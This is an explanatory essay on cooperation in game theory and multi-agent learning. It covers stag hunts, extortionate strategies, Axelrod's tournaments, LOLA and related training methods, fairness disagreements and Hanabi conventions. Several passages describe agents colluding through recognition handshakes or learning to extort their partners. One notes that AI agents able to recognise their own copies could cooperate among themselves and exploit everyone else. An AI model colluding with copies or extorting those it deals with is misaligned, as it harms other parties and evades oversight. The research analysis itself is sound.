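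A low cooperation rate doesn't show that an agent is playing irrationally. It may be making the best reply to its partner in a bad equilibrium. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that training agents to reach an equilibrium is not enough, because there are typically infinitely many equilibria and some are very bad.

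A high cooperation rate can also mislead. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round and each earn 3 points a round, and two players who cooperate unconditionally produce an identical record. But the second pair is not in equilibrium, since either player could earn 5 points a round by defecting. To tell the pairs apart, a researcher has to see how the agents respond to a defection, for instance by substituting a partner that defects once.

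### Is the repeated game really a stag hunt?

The repeated game may be mainly a problem of trust, since so much depends on what the players expect of each other. For example, in a simplified version, players can choose only tit for tat or always defect, and the probability p of another round is 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average.

Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round, or 30 over the expected ten rounds. Two constant defectors each earn 1 point a round, or 10 in all. When a constant defector plays a tit-for-tat player, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the nine expected rounds that follow, for a total of 14. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9.

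| | The other plays tit for tat | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You play tit for tat | You get 30, the other gets 30 | You get 9, the other gets 14 |
| You always defect | You get 14, the other gets 9 | You get 10, the other gets 10 |

Defection no longer dominates, because the best reply to tit for tat is now tit for tat, which scores 30 where constant defection scores 14. Constant defection is still the best reply to itself, scoring 10 where tit for tat scores 9. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player does too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could catch a hare alone.

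In *The Stag Hunt*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, Brian Skyrms (2001) showed how repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. His example used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6. He concluded that repetition changes the problem of cooperation without solving it, because a player who expects the other to defect will still defect.

How much a player needs to trust its partner varies widely between games. In the table above, a player who chooses tit for tat stands to lose 1 point if the partner always defects and to gain 16 if the partner reciprocates, so tit for tat is worth trying if the chance of reciprocation is at least 1 in 17, or about 6%. With the same payoffs, the chance would have to be at least 50% at p = 0.6, and at p = 0.5 the player would need to be certain. In Skyrms's example, the chance needed is two in three.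 An agent that cooperates in a long game may therefore be entirely selfish and see only a small chance that its partner will reciprocate. I would not take its cooperation as evidence that it would give anything up for its partner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haystack PDs Become Stag Hunts* explains how group selection can also produce a stag hunt. If small groups reproduce separately for enough generations before mixing, any prisoner's dilemma between their founders becomes a stag hunt. Groups that start with both cooperators and defectors end up mostly defectors, and groups of cooperators outgrow the rest.

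Abram Demski extends the argument in the LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. He claims that most real situations people describe as prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, or involve reputations or enforceable contracts, and so resemble stag hunts. He also points out that the folk theorem provides many good equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other, so players can agree that they want to cooperate and still disagree about the terms. In his example, two friends would like to meet for a drink but prefer different pubs, and each would rather go to the other's favourite than drink alone. If each insists on their own terms and enforces them with a grim trigger, they may both end up defecting forever.

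This is mostly right about repeated games, but the two-by-two table works only because it leaves out other policies. If unconditional cooperation is included, constant defection earns 50 points against it, while tit for tat earns 30. A player who expects to meet an unconditional cooperator should therefore exploit them, which is never the case in a stag hunt. Players are also still tempted to defect in each round. Tit for tat only discourages this by punishing defection in later rounds, which works only if the players can see what happened and expect to meet again.

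A reviewer of Demski's post objected that human lives are finite, so every real game has a latest possible round and backward induction should apply. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players don't know which round will be the last. She added that even when they do know, cooperation in a long game is nearly an equilibrium. For example, in a game of exactly 100 rounds against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates gets 300 points. The best possible deviation is to defect only in the final round, which gets 302 points, and a slightly noisy or inattentive player might not defect for two extra points.

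There is little evidence on whether "most" supposed prisoner's dilemmas fit Demski's description. One reader informally judged five examples from Wikipedia and counted four as fitting. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fitted well. Doping in sport fitted only at the stage of negotiating who would enforce the rules and how. Advertising did not fit, partly because the law restricts what rival companies can agree between them.

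Problems of trust can also be hard to solve. Skyrms describes models in which people copy whatever is working and occasionally try something at random. A population in these models spends almost all its time hunting hare if hare is the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to hunt stag or hare. People do better when they can choose their partners. In simulations by Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle, stag hunters learned to seek each other out, and if they did so quickly enough, the hare hunters ended up imitating them. A test that assigns partners at random doesn't measure the effect of choosing partners.

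### Extortion behind a high cooperation rate

For decades, game theorists generally assumed that no simple policy could force an unfair split of the gains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such policies exist. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. ("Strategy" here means the same as policy.) A player who uses one can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores:

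α × (own score) + β × (other's score) + γ = 0.

The player chooses the constants α, β and γ, within limits, and the other player cannot break the relation. With the usual payoffs, one version fixes the other player's average payoff at any chosen value between 1 and 3. Another version, extortion, can ensure that the player's surplus (what they earn above the mutual-defection payoff of 1) is, say, three times the other player's.

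Press and Dyson give a policy that does this. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × the other's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the other cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
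| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof of why this works. Each probability in the last column is a starting value plus 1/26 of the number in the middle column. The starting value is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and 0 if they have just defected. In the first row, for example, 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. The amount added is the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

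The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. The victim then averages 1.91 points and the extortioner 3.73. These averages mean that the extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds, so 82% of the two players' moves are cooperative. A reader who saw only that rate could mistake the extortion for a fairly good working relationship.

Tit for tat belongs to the same family, as the fair case in which both players' surpluses are equal. Press and Dyson also describe how a victim of extortion might resist. A victim who simply adjusts their play to raise their own score will end up giving in, but one with a theory of mind can realise that the extortioner might change strategy, and can refuse to cooperate until that happens. Refusing lowers both players' scores, and it works only if the extortioner is watching how the victim plays.

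Extortion does much worse in a population where successful policies spread. When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's surplus. Both demands can be met only if both surpluses are zero, so each player earns 1 point. These meetings become more frequent as extortion spreads. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members tended to copy successful players and sometimes tried new policies. With their settings, evolution did not favour extortion in populations of more than about ten. Extortion did help cooperation get started, though, by breaking up populations of constant defectors.

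An exception arose when the two players came from separate populations that changed at different speeds. The slower population could benefit from extortion because its members never played against each other and didn't quickly abandon it. In one simulation of hosts and the microbes living inside them, the slow-changing hosts took more than 90% of the surplus.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) also found that these policies tend to evolve into less coercive ones. The exception is policies that can recognise each other, which can exploit outsiders without extorting each other. This is a reason to be wary of self-play results for AI agents, because an agent that can identify copies of itself could cooperate perfectly with them and extort everyone else.

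Generous strategies, which are close to the opposite of extortionate ones, do well in large populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept a larger share of any shortfall from full mutual cooperation. A generous player never scores more than its partner, so a ranking by head-to-head wins would put these strategies near the bottom. Yet simulated populations, except very small ones, spent over 100 times as long near the most robust of these strategies as chance would predict.

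*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The programs never played each other, so they avoided the problem that holds extortion back in a single population.

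### Why a Hanabi score belongs to a team

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess and two-player poker, an agent's strength doesn't depend on who the opponent is. Bard and colleagues note that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria. The first player's average result, v, is the same in both. The first player's policy from one equilibrium guarantees an average of at least v against any opponent, and the second player's policy from the other keeps the first player from averaging more than v. When these two policies meet, the average result must therefore be exactly v, even though neither player prepared for the other. A researcher can therefore look for any equilibrium and know that the resulting agent has a guaranteed minimum average result.

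The argument fails when the players' interests are not opposed. In the tit-for-tat table, both matching pairs are equilibria, giving each player 30 points if both play tit for tat and 10 if both always defect. But if one player plays tit for tat and the other always defects, they get 9 and 14 points respectively. Tit for tat scores only 1 point less than the best possible reply to a constant defector.

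Two Hanabi policies that each come from a good equilibrium can score zero together if their conventions differ. For example, when one player uses colour hints to mark playable cards and the other uses them to mark useless ones, the team will discard cards it needs and lose lives on cards it can't play.

An agent's worst-case score is not a useful measure, because a sufficiently bad teammate can ruin any policy's score. An average over teammates is more informative, but it depends on which teammates are included and how often each appears. An agent that averages 24 points with copies of itself may not average 24 with other teammates.

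### The conflicts that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out

The prisoner's dilemma is one of many games in which two players each choose between two moves. If there are no ties, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 possible payoff tables. Relabelling the moves doesn't change a game, so only 144 are different. David Robinson and David Goforth arranged these 144 games in a kind of periodic table, in which neighbouring games differ by swapping two adjacent outcomes in one player's ranking.

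The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if both players come to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other (R > T instead of T > R), and Chicken if both come to prefer being exploited to mutual defection (S > P instead of P > S). *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) applies this to shared resources, where changes to the incentives can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game in which the players' interests are fully aligned. This classification uses only the order of the payoffs, but the continuation threshold depends on how much they differ.

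Several kinds of conflict are missing from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma:

- Disagreement over which good outcome to choose, as with the two friends and their pubs. Both players want to coordinate, but each wants to do it on their own terms.
- Brinkmanship. In Chicken, each player wants the other to back down, and the worst outcome is that neither does. Defecting is a gamble in Chicken, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is the safe choice.
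- Direct opposition. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Neither can afford to be predictable, and there is nothing to gain by cooperating.
- Unequal positions. Only 12 of the 144 games look the same from both sides, and the standard prisoner's dilemma is one of them. In most of the others, the players face different problems.

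Unequal payoffs can make a defection hard to interpret, even in a game very close to the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which only one player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The second player would return cooperation but can see that the first will defect, so it defects in self-defence. Each player's record shows one defection, although only the first was tempted to exploit the other.

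The standard game also doesn't let either player walk away. The encyclopedia discusses an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which pays both players something between P and R if either chooses it. Defection then no longer dominates, because opting out is the better reply to a defector. A player should therefore stay in only if they expect the other to cooperate. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that people earned more on average when they had this option, and that those who intended to cooperate did better with it while those who intended to defect generally did worse.

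## Tournaments and training in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In theory, many policies are reasonable for a self-interested player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so researchers have looked for good ones by experiment. They began with tournaments between hand-written programs and later turned to agents that learn their own policies. Both kinds of experiment have produced plenty of cooperation, but the results depend heavily on the other players.

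### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod asked 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write programs to play it. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200. The program with the most total points won.

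Tit for tat was the simplest of the 14 programs, and it came first with an average of 504 points a match. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament, whose entrants had his analysis of the first. Match lengths now varied by chance, so nobody could plan for the last round. The field grew to 63 programs, including the random one, and tit for tat won again.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, so it avoids unnecessary conflict. It retaliates, so a partner gains little by continuing to defect. It is forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as its partner does. It is also clear, so a partner can work out what it is doing and adapt. For decades, social scientists repeated these lessons as general advice about handling conflict.

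*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examines the scores from the first tournament to see how far the advice holds. The top eight programs were all nice and scored about 600 points against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other seven. Two of those seven, the programs of Downing and Graaskamp, affected the ranking so much that Axelrod called them "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 against each of them. The other nice programs scored between 158 and 601 against Downing's program and at most 433 against Graaskamp's.

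If you take those two programs out and add up the remaining scores, tit for tat drops from first place to eighth, behind all the other nice programs. This is partly because it kept rewarding the random program, which would never reciprocate. Tit for tat scored 441 against it, while two of the other nice programs scored 598.

Rapoport and colleagues also tried a two-stage format, in which three groups of five programs each send a winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs into groups, tit for tat won 11% of the tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%. The finals were extremely close, because nice programs nearly always cooperate with each other. When only the top eight programs played, tit for tat finished about four points behind the winner, out of nearly 4,800. The order of the nice programs was therefore close to an accident. The more reliable finding is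 that nice programs did well in this field under either format, winning 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for tat then comes last with no wins, since it can never outscore its partner. A program that came 11th on points won the most matches. I don't think this counts against tit for tat, because a program that always defects can never lose a match, however few points it collects. But it does show how much a program's rank depends on the scoring rule. In the first tournament, the rankings by points and by wins were practically unrelated.

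The payoffs also affect how often people cooperate. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments in which people played seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs and cooperated in 27% to 77% of rounds, depending on the version.

### A team that won by collusion

Researchers marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's tournament with a new one in 2004. Unlike in the original, moves sometimes went wrong at random, and entrants could submit more than one program. Entrants submitted 223 programs in total. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with a method that let computer agents "collude".

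*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the Southampton team's method. The team's programs opened every match with a prearranged sequence of moves that served as a password. When two of them recognised each other, one became the "master" and defected for the rest of the match, while the other became the "slave" and cooperated. The master earned 5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. The team's programs defected against any program that didn't know the password, which held down the scores of the master's rivals. Southampton programs took the top three places.

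In a book chapter on the contest, Rogers, Dash and colleagues say that several other researchers entered teams for the same reason. The organisers ranked each program separately, so a team lost nothing when its slaves gave up points. The same trick worked the following year, when the top two programs in the noisy category both had large numbers of slaves giving them points. The best version of DBS, a program that models its opponent and allows for accidental moves, came third out of 165 in that category.

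The Southampton programs solved the real problem of recognising each other by their moves alone when some of those moves went wrong. But a master's score mostly reflects how many slaves its designers entered, and is almost no guide to how well it would do with an independent partner. A researcher who looked only at the slaves would find them remarkably self-sacrificing, and would be just as mistaken about how they treat strangers.

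### Strategies trained to win tournaments

By 2017, volunteers had collected over 200 strategies in a free software library named after Axelrod. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used it to train new ones. Their most successful strategy is a lookup table that lists a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the strategy's own last two moves. The researchers filled in the table with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a group of candidates and keeps those that score best against the library's strategies.

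They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times because some strategies play partly at random. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.96 points a round, just under the 3 points for mutual cooperation. DBS, in 12th place, was the best strategy designed by people. Tit for tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

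Like tit for tat, the best trained strategies never defect first, settle into mutual cooperation with other strong strategies, and retaliate quickly. But they also exploit weak strategies, which tit for tat does not. They win only a minority of their matches, and none of the 15 highest scorers is among the 15 strategies with the most wins. Constant defection is near the top of the ranking by wins, followed by several extortionate strategies of the kind that Press and Dyson described.

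Harper and colleagues trained their strategies on members of the same library that they used for the tournament. The strategies learned to beat this collection and might do worse against new kinds of opponents.

Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies to take over a simulated population in which successful strategies multiply. Two of these strategies used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. The Southampton team had designed its handshake deliberately, but this one emerged because the training rewarded it, so collusion between copies may arise even when the designer doesn't intend it.

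Axelrod's advice also depends on the conditions of play, since accidental defections lock tit-for-tat players into retaliating against each other. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Wu and Axelrod ran variants of tit for tat against the entries from the second tournament, with 1% of moves going wrong. The two that did well were generous tit for tat, which sometimes lets a defection pass, and contrite tit for tat, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes. When Harper and colleagues raised the error rate to 5%, DBS came first.

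Errors can even reverse the advice about niceness. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) examines the winners of many tournaments. Winners of noisy tournaments cooperated in less than 35% of rounds, and winners of tournaments in which matches ended at random cooperated in less than 10%. Axelrod's second tournament also ended matches at random, but tit for tat won it. The results may differ because of how soon matches were likely to end, since cooperation is worthwhile only if enough rounds are likely to follow.

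*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a still larger field of 272 strategies, combining the original programs from 1980 with modern ones. None of the originals finished higher than 16th. The paper's revised advice is to be nice when matches are long or free of errors, retaliate readily in short matches, be generous in noisy ones, and adjust to how cooperative the field is. This advice is sensible, but a player has to know a good deal about the tournament to follow it.

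### Why two independent learners end up defecting

In a tournament, the programs have fixed policies. When two agents instead learn from playing each other, each trying only to raise its own score, both usually learn to defect.

A simple kind of policy shows why. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Familiar policies are special cases:

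| Policy | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only I cooperated | After only the other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained learner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When two untrained learners play each other, each works out how its score would change if it slightly raised or lowered each of the five probabilities in its policy, treating the other agent's policy as fixed. It then moves each probability in the direction that raises its score.

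The other learner cooperates half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. With the usual payoffs, defecting against it earns an average of 3 points a round, and cooperating earns 1.5. Defecting also doesn't reduce the learner's later points, because the other learner's next move doesn't depend on it. So the learner lowers all five of its probabilities of cooperating, and the other learner does the same.

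Now suppose both cooperate about 30% of the time. Defecting earns 2.2 points on average and cooperating earns 0.9. More generally, if the other agent cooperates with probability q regardless of what the learner does, defecting earns 1 + q points more than cooperating. This advantage shrinks as the other agent cooperates less, but it never falls below 1 point, so both learners defect more and more often until they almost always defect.

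An agent would gain by cooperating if the other agent reciprocated strongly enough. At the starting point, cooperating loses an agent 1.5 points, and each extra cooperative move by the other agent gains it about 3.5. Counting only the next round, the other agent would therefore have to be about 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. In practice, researchers start the agents with random probabilities, so some pairs will reciprocate a little, but few will reciprocate that much. The agents also see less evidence in favour of cooperating as they defect more. Once each cooperates in only 10% of rounds, both cooperate in about 1%, so they rarely find out what mutual cooperation could lead to.

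An agent could escape mutual defection by becoming a reciprocator, because its partner would then learn that cooperating earns more points. But a learner that treats its partner's policy as fixed counts only the points it immediately loses by rewarding cooperation, not the later benefit of changing its partner's behavior.

### Learning that takes the other learner into account

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early form of opponent shaping. Each agent adjusts its policy to improve the score it expects after its partner has taken one more step of learning.

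Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' sets of probabilities, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total scores. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where ∇₁V₁ lists how fast its score rises with each of its own probabilities and δ is a small step size. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the size of the learning step that it expects from its partner.

The extra term multiplies two effects. The first, ∇₂V₁, is how much the agent would gain if its partner changed policy. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is how much the agent can change what its partner has reason to learn. If the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates, the partner has more reason to learn to cooperate. That would benefit the agent, so the term pushes this probability up. If the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner defects, the partner has less reason to cooperate,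 so the term pushes that probability down. Together, these effects push the agent towards tit for tat.

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, which means they almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of them learned something like tit for tat. When a LOLA agent trained with an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more.

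The researchers also tried LOLA in the Coin Game, a small video game in which a red player and a blue player collect coins. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When two LOLA agents played together, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour.

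That version of LOLA has access to its partner's policy parameters, the numbers that determine how the partner plays. An agent that meets a stranger won't have them. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents estimate these numbers from their partners' moves, the share of collected coins that matched the collector's own colour fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that players who ignore colour would get.

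Another problem with LOLA, which Willi, Letcher and colleagues point out in *COLA* (2022), is that each agent treats its partner as an ordinary learner, even when the partner is also using LOLA. They call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape its partner without allowing for the partner doing the same. As a result, LOLA can push agents away from a stable outcome where ordinary learners would have settled.

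### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Meulemans and colleagues found a way to train an agent to shape its partner without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. Their agent plays a long series of games with a partner that updates its policy after each batch of games. The agent remembers the whole series and learns to maximise its total score. If defecting now would make the partner less cooperative ten games later, the resulting loss would lower that total.

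The researchers used this setting to study why such agents come to cooperate, and found that the cooperation arises from extortion. Against an ordinary learner, an agent does best by playing so that its partner learns to cooperate, and then taking advantage of that cooperation. In one set of experiments, the trained agents defected little early in the series and exploited their partners towards the end. But when two extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and they end up in mutual cooperation.

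Groups that contained both learning-aware agents and ordinary learners came to cooperate robustly, even when they started out always defecting. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. They had no partners whose gradual learning they could observe, so they could not discover that their own behaviour could influence that learning.

This also helps explain why LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking a learning step from the partner's current policy, so it trains against something close to a real LOLA opponent and against an ordinary learner at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues found that when LOLA agents look many learning steps ahead, the simulated partner becomes too different from the real one. The agents' scores then fall because each tries to extort the other.

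Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in a simplified version of a game called Clean Up, where apples grow faster if a player cleans a nearby river. Players earn points only for picking apples, so each does better if the other cleans. A player can also zap the other, which freezes it for a while. Two learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained by earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, they got their partners to do most of the cleaning. This split was unfair, but the partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods.

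### Working out who the partner is

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) simplified the approach further in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that take in a history one item at a time. These networks can adapt during a game by using the moves so far, without any change to their internal settings. Researchers call this in-context learning, and large language models can do it too.

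Each agent played games of 100 rounds. In half of the games its partner was another learning agent, and in the other half its partner was a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The agents learned to defect when the researchers told them who their partner was or trained them only with another learner. Either change removes the need to identify a partner during the game, and an agent that never has to do that doesn't become responsive enough for its partner to influence.

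The researchers checked this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed policies, and it learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adapted within a game. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

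This is good evidence for the mechanism because each stage isolates one step of it. The last stage was less reliable with a second, more standard training method. Agents trained that way also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

Weis and colleagues suggest that training on diverse partners could lead much larger models to cooperate. That remains a conjecture, since their networks were tiny and played only the prisoner's dilemma. The fixed length of 100 rounds is another reason for caution. They argue that networks this small play such a game as if it had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last few.

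The agents' cooperation was also selective. Partway through training, they tried to extort their partner at the start of each game. They later cooperated with other learners, but mostly defected once they had identified a partner as a fixed policy that didn't reciprocate. They had learned to cooperate with partners who could punish defection, so they can't be expected to treat a more passive partner equally well.

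### When cooperators disagree about what is fair

In all these versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it is obvious what cooperation means, because the payoffs are the same for both players and the natural agreement is for both to cooperate in every round. The two friends who preferred different pubs had a harder problem. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that this kind of problem is common in real negotiations, where reasonable people can disagree about which agreement is fairest.

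Their simplest example is a lopsided version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose a concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently:

| | The second player chooses Bach | The second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chooses Bach | First gets 4, second gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| The first player chooses Stravinsky | Both get 0 | Both get 2 |

Bach gives the largest total, 5 points compared with 4 for Stravinsky, but the worse-off player does better with Stravinsky, getting 2 points instead of 1. Tossing a coin can also be defended on principle, because it gives the highest product of the two players' average payoffs. So two companies could each train an agent in good faith to be fair, and the agents could still choose different concerts.

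Stastny and colleagues tested this with LOLA and with a method based on tit for tat, which trains one policy to pursue a chosen idea of fairness and another to punish a partner that departs from it. Agents from separate training runs generally cooperated when paired in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the lopsided concert game and a lopsided version of the Coin Game, they did much worse if they had different ideas of fairness.

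In the new Coin Game, two players earn the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. A player who dislikes inequality will therefore expect the worse-off player to take some other coins alone. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by either standard, two agents that both wanted the largest total scored 0.82, and two that both disliked inequality scored 0.95. When the first player wanted the largest total and the second disliked inequality, the pair scored only 0.12. Agents using the tit-for-tat method sometimes mistook their partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

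With those two roles reversed, the score was 0.92, probably because neither player was asking for more than the other was willing to give. So differing principles harm cooperation when each side's principle favours itself, which is common in negotiations.

Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts more than one standard of fairness. If its partner seems to be following a different acceptable standard, the agent may switch to that one, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible. However, a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on a single standard, which the flexible agent will end up following. The experiments also assumed that both agents knew each other's payoffs, but real negotiators often have reason to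 misrepresent theirs.

### What can be learned from these experiments

A tournament ranks policies among a particular set of entrants under one scoring rule. Its results can refute a general claim, such as that tit for tat is the best way to play, but they can't establish one, because somebody can always enter a new program that might change the ranking. The training experiments can show that selfish agents can learn to cooperate, and removing parts of the design can show which conditions the agents need. The experiments can't measure how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory.

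The choice of partners limits the training experiments too. Researchers have mostly tested their agents on partners they built themselves, often by the same method. Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a tournament against four older learning algorithms, where it had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma. But all the agents in that tournament learned by playing each other over 1,000 games, far more practice than strangers usually get.

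More complex policies also make it harder to see what an agent has learned. When a policy consists of five probabilities, a researcher can look up how the agent responds to a defection. A neural network can't be read this way, so researchers have to test it with different partners, as Weis and colleagues did when they trained an extortioner against a frozen agent.

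## Hanabi agents paired with copies and with strangers

An agent can play Hanabi almost perfectly with copies of itself and still score close to zero with another agent that does equally well with its own copies. Much of the research since 2019 has therefore focused on agents that can play with partners they have never met. This work has largely succeeded in the two-player game, at least when both partners were trained with the same method.

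### Scores with copies in 2019

Bard and colleagues reported scores for four hand-written programs and three agents trained by reinforcement learning, each playing only with copies of itself. The table shows average scores out of 25, with a dash where they gave no result.

| | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
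| FireFlower (hand-written) | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot (hand-written) | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat (hand-written) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD (learned) | 23.92 | – | – | – |

The learners did reasonably well in the two-player game but badly in the five-player game. With five players, WTFWThat averaged 24.89 and got a perfect score in 91.5% of its games. The best learner, ACHA, averaged 16.80 and never got a perfect score, even after training for 20 billion turns.

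More practice would probably not have helped many of the ACHA agents. When Bard and colleagues trained two-player agents 50 times with the same settings, about a third of the agents finished below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. They had settled into poor conventions, and neither player could raise the score by changing strategy alone.

Agents with similar averages can also differ in style. In the two-player game, SmartBot's average is slightly higher than FireFlower's, but FireFlower got a perfect score in 52.6% of games and SmartBot in only 29.6%. FireFlower's programmer designed it to complete all five stacks as often as possible, which sometimes means taking risks that lower the average.

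### How one hint can instruct four players

HatBot takes its method from logic puzzles in which people have to work out the colour of the hat on their own head. In a five-player game everyone holds four cards, so a player could receive eight simple pieces of advice, to play or discard any one of the four. HatBot numbers the advice to play the first to fourth card 0 to 3, and the advice to discard them 4 to 7.

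The player giving the hint also has eight options, because they can name a rank or a colour to any of four teammates. These are also numbered 0 to 7. All eight are always available, since every hand contains at least one rank and one colour.

Suppose it is Anna's turn. She looks at each teammate's hand and uses a fixed rule, which all the players know, to decide what that teammate should do. (The numbering here is only an illustration.)

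| Teammate | Anna's advice | Number of the advice | Number for a rank hint to this teammate | Number for a colour hint to this teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Play the second card | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Carla | Discard the third card | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Dev | Play the fourth card | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Ella | Discard the first card | 4 | 3 | 7 |

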